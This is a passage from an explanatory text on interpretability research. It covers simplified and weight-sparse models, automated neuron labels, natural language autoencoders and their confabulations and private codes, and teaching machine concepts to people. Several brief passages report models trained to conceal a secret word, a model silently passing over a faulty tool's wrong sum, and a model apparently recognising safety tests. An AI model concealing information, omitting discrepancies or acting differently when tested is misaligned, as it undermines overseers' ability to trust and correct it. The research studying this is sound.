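An account that leaves out little on the inputs used to build it may leave out much more on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which the model has to close each bracket with one of the matching type. They then simplified one attention step in ways researchers often use before interpreting a model, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

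One simplified model kept only the four directions along which the activations in the original model's attention step varied most. On familiar arrangements of brackets, it made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

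Another simplification made the attention step consider only the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better, so an account based on it would have overstated the original model's ability there. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, trained to complete Java code, on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger where a prediction depended on one precise rule and smaller where many nearby clues contributed.

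This can happen in the colour network. If every input is a shade of red, only neuron A varies and neuron B is always zero, so an account that ignores neuron B has no remainder. For the first full green input, the account predicts a quarter green and a quarter blue, but the network outputs full green.

A small remainder is therefore reassuring only for inputs similar to those it was measured on. Similarly, Ameisen's team point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the original model's. They trained on varied text and made the features match every layer, which should reduce this risk, but they cannot rule it out, so they check each mechanism afterwards.

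### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also change the network so that there is less to leave out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

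The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error within a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end, where that value determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. This account leaves those out, but they are few enough to list.

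A second account predicted a failure. The model tells whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability started to close them wrongly. Predicting this failure in advance is stronger evidence for the account than a good score on familiar inputs.

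For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that these models will ever match the most capable ones. They explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day each, and chose those three because they looked simple.

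Researchers have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators that convert activations between the two, so that the sparse model might serve as a readable replacement. The results are preliminary, and the question is again whether the replacement works the same way as the original.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for meaning in single weights, but it also cites a post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful". One reason for caution is that the circuits' scores come from freezing the rest of the network at its average values, and this kind of choice changed the scores for GPT-2. But Gao's team also removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network running. Performance fell sharply, so the rest of the network did not contain backups that could fully replace the circuit.

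*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for circuits by splitting up the weights. Weights stay the same for every input, so an account of them might also cover inputs that nobody has tried. But they are hard to read directly. When Ameisen's team listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many led to unrelated features. Two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that never affects anything. Favoring features that often occur together made the list much more readable, but it also made the list depend on a particular collection of texts, so the account may again fail on unfamiliar ones.

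### Whether the remainder will shrink

Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" interpretability research programme, which aims at complete understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which aims at useful interventions. Leo Gao, the first author of the work on sparse transformers, argues for full understanding. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, and his colleagues argue for partial but useful understanding. In a May 2025 article, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for complete mechanisms, arguing that complex systems resist this kind of reduction.

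The sparse circuits are the best evidence for Gao's position. They suggest that ordinary models are hard to interpret partly because of how people train them, not just because of the task, and larger sparse models were more capable and easier to interpret. But these circuits perform tasks with short rules, such as closing quotation marks and counting brackets. A model that knows about millions of things might have a readable circuit for each and still be far too large for anyone to read.

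Hendrycks and Hiscott can point to the size of the accounts. At ten words per label, a list of Haiku's 30 million transcoder features would run to 300 million words, and the features would still miss a fifth of what they were meant to reproduce. Adding features reduces that error, with diminishing returns, but also makes each feature narrower. In Ameisen's tests, the replacement model's responses to interventions also matched the original model's slightly less well as the number of features grew. An account can therefore capture more of the activations while becoming harder to read and no more faithful to the steps of the computation.

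A better set of concepts might shorten accounts of language models. Modular multiplication, for example, looked messy until someone described it in terms of exponents. Even if a whole model is complex, short accounts of its parts can be true.

Nanda's position requires only partial accounts like these. Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Tom McGrath, writing for Neuronpedia, compare understanding AI models to biology, because the mechanisms of both emerge without anyone designing them. An account that leaves out most of the model can still predict what happens when someone changes one part, as one of Haiku's medical cases shows. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The graph attributed this to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed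 those features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct problems, which it had also represented as possible diagnoses.

It is hard to know when such a prediction will hold. Lee and colleagues report that the effect of changing a feature can vary widely from one input to another, and they want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone relies on them to evaluate a model. An engineer who uses a partial account to correct a wrong answer can check the correction by rerunning the model. This check isn't available when a partial account is used to show that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour, because the behaviour could be in the part that the account leaves out.

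## Turning internal states into sentences

Writing accounts by hand is slow. Gao's team spent about a day on each sparse circuit, and a large model can have millions of features to name, so researchers have tried using language models to write the descriptions. These descriptions are usually easy to read, but checking whether they are true takes more work.

### A label for every neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activity on each token and proposed a label, such as "days of the week". It then predicted the neuron's activity from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons but noted, in its announcement of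 the same title, that people wrote better ones. About 1,700 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of these top labels. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the words that fit it and on no others. On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50 per cent of the words that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" in one test sentence but not on "2003" in another.

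The original score missed such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will is about 0.5 per cent.

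Huang and colleagues also changed neurons' values to test whether the neurons had the causal roles their labels implied. They used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", where the next word depends on the labelled concept, and gave the neuron the value it had for a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons had those roles. One likely reason is that the model spreads concepts over many neurons. A fitted combination of 16 neurons with similar labels matched a label better than one neuron did, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the two kinds of error. But 16 neurons chosen at random scored 0.69.

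The labels were also often ambiguous. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" could include or exclude 2003, so a label may itself need explaining.

Researchers later applied the same approach to features from sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) unified many competing ways to score labels in one mathematical framework. But a label describes one component over many texts, so someone who wants to know what a model represents at one moment still has to combine the labels of all the active components.

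### From activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation at once. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to three Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

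- The *verbaliser* receives an activation in the place where the model would normally receive a token, and writes a few short passages about it.
- The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from.

Training reduces the difference between the original activation, h, and the rebuilt one, ĥ:

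loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences over all positions in the list. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It generates several texts for one activation, and training makes the texts that led to smaller errors more likely.

Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

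FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. This is the same measure as "squared error removed" in the colour network, so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so converting the activations to English and back lost 20 to 40 per cent of the variation.

A verbaliser can reach a low loss with false sentences. Suppose every input to the colour network is pure red, green or blue, equally often, and the verbaliser may write only one word. It writes "red" for red, "blue" for green and "green" for blue. The reconstructor can learn to turn "blue" into the activation for green and "green" into the activation for blue. The FVE is then 1, though two thirds of the descriptions are false. A reconstructor that mapped each word to the activation for the colour it names would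 give an FVE of −1 on the same descriptions.

Training keeps the verbaliser's text close to ordinary English in two ways. Claude Opus 4.5 first guesses what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each of a set of passages, and the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from these guesses, which is enough for an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving far from this style. In some early runs without the guesses, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

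A description is limited to fewer than 500 tokens, while training passages can be longer. The verbaliser therefore can't copy out the whole input, although it sometimes quotes sentences from it. Each description is easy to read but covers only one token at one layer. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation could take 5 million tokens.

### A rabbit and a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, reordering the passages and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mainly on the text's meaning rather than particular word choices.

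The researchers also checked whether a description could predict the effect of an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version. They scaled the difference between the two and added it to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

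Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

A second edit is more informative because it did not contain the expected answer. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

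Other tests compare the descriptions with facts that researchers already know. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's activations and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

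In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions about writers, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay. The descriptions can therefore bring out information that a model does not give when asked directly.

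### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain many *confabulations*, fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a text states that the real name of the performer Jonn Hart is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified a passage about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

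General claims are more reliable than specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA, in which 64 per cent of claims about themes were true of the input, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

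Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. One might expect confabulation to decrease, because removing a true claim from a description harms the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the FVE rose. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of the NLA's claims that were true of the input fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

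These studies used different models and automatic judges, so their percentages are hard to compare. None of them found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### What the method does not describe

Even a perfectly accurate NLA could not provide a mechanistically faithful account by itself, because it would describe a state and not a computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that NLAs currently give no insight into the algorithms a model carries out, how representations combine across layers, or how they are arranged geometrically. For the absolute-value network, an NLA might describe the activation as representing a negative number of size 3, but it would not show that the output is the sum of two neurons.

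Some information in an activation may be impossible to put into words. The verbaliser that writes the description is also a complete language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can trace a sentence in the description back to the part of the activation that led to it.

Claims about why a model gave an answer seem especially hard to extract. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option. They removed the mark to see which wrong answers changed, then tested whether NLA descriptions could show which wrong answers were due to the mark. Performance improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

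### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training measures whether a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first, that a state is active on apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", identifies the state. The second, that the model is choosing to break bad news gently, is a claim about what the state does.

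If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part of the description alone, deleting the second part doesn't change the reconstruction. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, also leaves the reconstruction unchanged, unless the new words happen to affect it. An intervention could distinguish these versions, since they imply different results from changing the activation.

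The same problem can arise when every statement is true. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku has an internal state for Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, they would get the same score.

Some evidence suggests that training removes unnecessary text. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description that their NLA first learned from. Further training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, probably because it used up limited space without helping the reconstructor. A claim that remains after training is therefore more likely to be useful for reconstruction.

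A false claim about the right topic can evidently help reconstruct an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing false claims related to the input harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the activation, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to bring the two closer.

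Their distinction is less sharp in some cases. Suppose a model's activation when it plans to write "rabbit" differs from its activation when it has just read "rabbit". A description that confused the two would then lead to a worse reconstruction, as long as the reconstructor took the words in their usual sense. A correct statement about what a state is for can therefore score higher, but this isn't guaranteed.

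### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstructions depend on individual claims. Dingeto took descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. If the reconstruction got clearly worse, it had depended on that claim.

Reconstructions from the original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they depended on only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims, or between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent depending on how large a change counts. This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control experiment, a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

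In Dingeto's tests, paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstructions, but hiding the content words made them much worse. The reconstructor therefore seems to use the gist of a description, such as its topic, and little of the detail. Probes recovered the gist of the input from the activations about three times as accurately as they recovered specific facts. This suggests that many details of the input were missing from the activations, though the verbaliser still included details in its descriptions.

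Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result by using the reconstructor to turn candidate descriptions into activations and checking which came closest to the original. The right description came closest in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed. The second test covered only 35 conversations and had a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so its result is compatible with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

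Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's description was true and the altered copy false. That assumption is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found that the input contradicted or did not support 93 per cent of the claims made by Anthropic's published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false statements. The experiment still supports Dingeto's result that changing one claim has little effect on the reconstruction, but it doesn't show how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

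### Private codes

The exchange of "blue" and "green" in the colour example is a *private code*, meaning that the reconstruction depends on a statement that is false in ordinary English. Dingeto found such codes in small networks trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. The codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training. For the coded items, the reconstruction depended on the NLA's statement 30 to 80 percentage points more often than the statement was true.

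To check whether these were private codes, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's texts. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True statements kept their effect, so the drop was not simply due to the new reconstructor being worse.

A paraphrase test can miss a code in which words consistently stand for the wrong things. If "blue" stands for green, then "the colour of a clear sky" may stand for green too, because the paraphrase preserves the false meaning. Paraphrasing had little effect in Anthropic's tests, which is good evidence against codes hidden in the choice of words but weaker evidence against consistent falsehoods.

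Zhang and Turner showed that an NLA for a real language model can work with almost entirely false descriptions. They asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage, and used these instead of its usual guesses at the start of training. Only 0.7 per cent of the resulting NLA's claims were true, but it had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained normally.

They suggest two explanations. The false claims may have varied with the input in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. Or the reconstructor may have needed only a few true fragments, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. In support of the second explanation, an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's usual guesses, the part about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

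### Checking by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for general themes and repeated claims, using them to form hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses in other ways. They do not treat a high FVE as proof that a description is true.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and an attribution graph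 supported this.

These checks are convincing because the training data and the graph do not depend on the NLA's wording. Reading for themes is safer than trusting details, but a reader learns less from it, since they could often find the theme in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tests they used to measure progress during training.

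Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as for finding a model's hidden aims. For example, there is no independent check on whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe such a belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

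Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes. But a state that represented only the artificial style of the prompts would follow them too, so the experiment does not show that the state is a belief about being tested. They propose reporting the identifying and explanatory parts of a description separately, and testing a sample of the explanatory claims by intervention. The editing method used on the rabbit could make these tests fairly easy to run. If changing a claim does not change the reconstruction, the score is not evidence for that claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

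### Training for truth

Another response is to change the training so that descriptions contain fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check each description against the input and reward true claims. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Using it only for the last 50 steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. This method can't reward true claims about the model's processing, though, because the input doesn't show whether they are true.

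Dingeto proposes changing the network under study instead. The method, RECAP, trains the network to keep chosen facts easy for simple predictors to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, the share of true statements rose from 6 to about 45 per cent. A probe worked better than the NLA's text. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP.

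RECAP works only for facts chosen beforehand, and those facts become harder to read again unless developers continue the extra training. A readable fact may also play no part in the model's behaviour. When Dingeto changed the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed. RECAP can therefore make it easier to check statements about what an activation contains, but it doesn't show what the model does with that content.

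Lek and colleagues keep the original network and change the verbaliser's training signal. Because they scale all activations to length 1, the lowest average loss a reconstructor can achieve for a given text is

2 − 2‖m‖

where m is the average of all the activations that fit the text. The loss therefore depends only on that average, and a text can be informative without changing it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The text "It lies on the east–west line" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as all four directions do. The lowest loss is 2 with or without the text, so the verbaliser gets no reward for writing it.

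The *Flow-NLA* method adds random noise to the activation and gives the reconstructor both the noisy version and the text. Suppose the activation points east and the noisy version points roughly north-east. The noisy version alone could have come from an activation pointing north or east, but the text rules out north. The method gives a higher reward to texts that help the reconstructor remove noise at many noise levels.

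The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models. A claim counts as unsupported if the input contradicts it or doesn't back it up. Accuracy measures how well another language model, given only the description, could answer questions about the input, such as its topic or language.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
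|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims without making the descriptions much less informative, but most claims still lacked support. The argument about averages explains why the new signal can reward more kinds of information, but not why the verbaliser should produce fewer unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues treat that as a question for experiments. They also note that the new signal does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness.

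### What a good reconstruction score shows

A high FVE shows that a description, read by the reconstructor trained alongside it, carries a lot of information about the activation. That is a real achievement for a few short passages, and it makes a description that has nothing to do with the activation unlikely. But the FVE is a poor guide to how many of the claims are true:

| NLA | FVE | Claims true of the input |
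|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, started from false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 24% to 64%, depending on the kind of claim |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because Zhang and Turner used the same model and the same judge for both. The scores are nearly equal, but one NLA's claims were true about ten times as often as the other's. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE and apparently the most accurate claims, although differences between the models and judges may explain part of this.

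A true description can also have a low score. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it doesn't distinguish one from another, and its FVE would be about zero. A description needs to be specific to score well, and specific claims are the ones NLAs most often get wrong.

Someone who wants to rely on a particular sentence therefore has to test that sentence. Readers can usually check a sentence about the input against the input itself, but testing a sentence about what the model is doing, as with the planned rhyme, has to involve the model's behaviour. The mouse edit supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was planning to write "rabbit", but not the other sentences in the same description.

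## Concepts that people have no words for

An accurate account of a network may still be useless to a reader because it is too long or depends on a concept the reader lacks. For example, the account of clock multiplication that uses exponents is short, but someone who has never learned about exponents can't follow it.

A definition can sometimes remove the first obstacle by adding to the second. Suppose an idea takes 200 words to explain and an account uses it 50 times. Repeating the explanation takes 10,000 words, while defining a one-word name and using it 50 times takes 250. The reader still has to learn the definition, which counts towards the account's length. New words therefore shorten an account only when the same ideas recur, and they don't remove the limits on how briefly a complex function can be described.

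### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the concepts a machine uses and the concepts a person understands as two overlapping sets. Concepts in both sets need no translation. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort or a good explanation. The ones people could never understand are *alien concepts*. If a network's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, a readable account could do little more than mark where they occur.

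Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism has two versions. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures and say they don't argue for the truth of either. They do argue that interpretability researchers should reconsider their plans if someone disproves the weak version.

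Both versions apply only to intelligences within a certain "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, a defender of the strong version could dismiss any counterexample by saying it falls outside the class. It would also be hard to prove that a concept is alien, because a failure to explain it may only mean nobody has found the right explanation yet.

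### Time, memory and attention

People can add new concepts to their language, which is one reason for optimism. They define new terms using old ones, then use the new terms in further definitions, as when they learn multiplication, then powers, then logarithms. The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that a general explainer can in time grasp any explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this idea to the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, even if their parts are very different.

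Working through a language model's trace by hand would simulate the model without explaining it, so the comparison supports less than it seems to. Optimists also need to show that the steps can be grouped into ideas a person can hold in mind.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have limited memory and attention and read slowly, but under the strong version, people get as much time as they need, along with notes, concise explanations and other aids. That makes it easier to defend but less useful to someone who has to read an account this year. For example, if 1 per cent of the 30 million features that researchers extracted from Claude 3.5 Haiku required a new concept, and each concept took an hour to learn, the total would be 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Nobody could learn all these concepts, even though none would be alien. Specialists could divide the work, as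 scientists do, but then no single person would understand the whole network.

Limited attention could make even a single concept hard to grasp. Suppose a feature is active only when an input meets 40 conditions that follow no pattern. A reader could list the conditions on a page and check them one by one, but that would be more like following a small trace than grasping a new concept.

### Lessons from a chess program

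There is some evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players might not have.

They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and searched for simple directions that could explain AlphaZero's plans. They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable to another AI system that had not already learned it. It also had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from those on human games, which suggested that it was new. The second filter removed 27 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first.

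Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages imply these numbers of correct answers:

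| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 16 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 6 |

(The third gain is 16.7 points before rounding.) All four players improved, but their combined score rose only from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The results suggest that top players can learn some of these concepts but don't precisely measure the effect of the teaching.

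These results are also weak evidence about how common alien concepts are. The first filter had already removed concepts that another AI system could not learn, and the researchers chose grandmasters partly because such strong players were the people most likely to understand AlphaZero's ideas. Even so, the teaching apparently failed for one concept, which involved giving up material for more space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the teaching but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

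Schut and colleagues taught with examples, so they didn't need a shared language. The players could still discuss much of what they saw in ordinary chess terms. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's line moved a bishop to a square where the opponent was likely to attack it with a pawn, then retreated it. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but after seeing AlphaZero's line called the detour clever because the advanced pawn would become a target. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on that concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

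Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against human principles. So a concept can be new even to experts and still be at least partly describable in words they know. But a player who finds AlphaZero's move may have found it for different reasons, so the scores are evidence that the players and AlphaZero agree on moves, but not that they reach them by the same steps.

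### Inventing words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose giving machine concepts new names because familiar ones can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the neuron responds to what people mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

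The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Hewitt and colleagues agree that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length. But they argue that people need short names to use concepts easily and combine them, as the word "house" makes "houseboat" possible. Their argument is mainly about the length of accounts, not about concepts that nobody could explain.

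To give a language model a new word, they add a token to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents that token. The rest of the model stays the same, so the word has no effect unless someone uses it. They tried this with Gemma, a Google model with public weights:

- *Length.* Gemma never met requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words in their test. Replacing "ensure" in the request with a new word made it meet them much more often.
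- *Variety.* When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. A new word for "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.
- *Quality.* A third word stood for answers that Gemma itself rated highly. Requests for extremely good answers in this sense got an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, compared with 3.2 for requests for answers that were extremely "not good".

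Only the third word conveys a concept from the machine to people, since the first two convey human concepts to the machine. What people learned from the third is easy to put in ordinary English. Gemma tended to give refusals low ratings, and an answer written to get a high rating from it was effusive.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a small version of Gemma on new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked it to explain the words. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the change, the model's longer explanations 83 per cent, and its best one-word synonyms 39 per cent. For one concept, answers that use "like" very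 often, the new word produced the full change but its explanation produced only 32 per cent.

Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". They look like English and pass the test, but few people would guess their effect on the model. A test for human understanding would have to check whether a person can predict the model's behaviour from the explanation.

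### What a model can easily name

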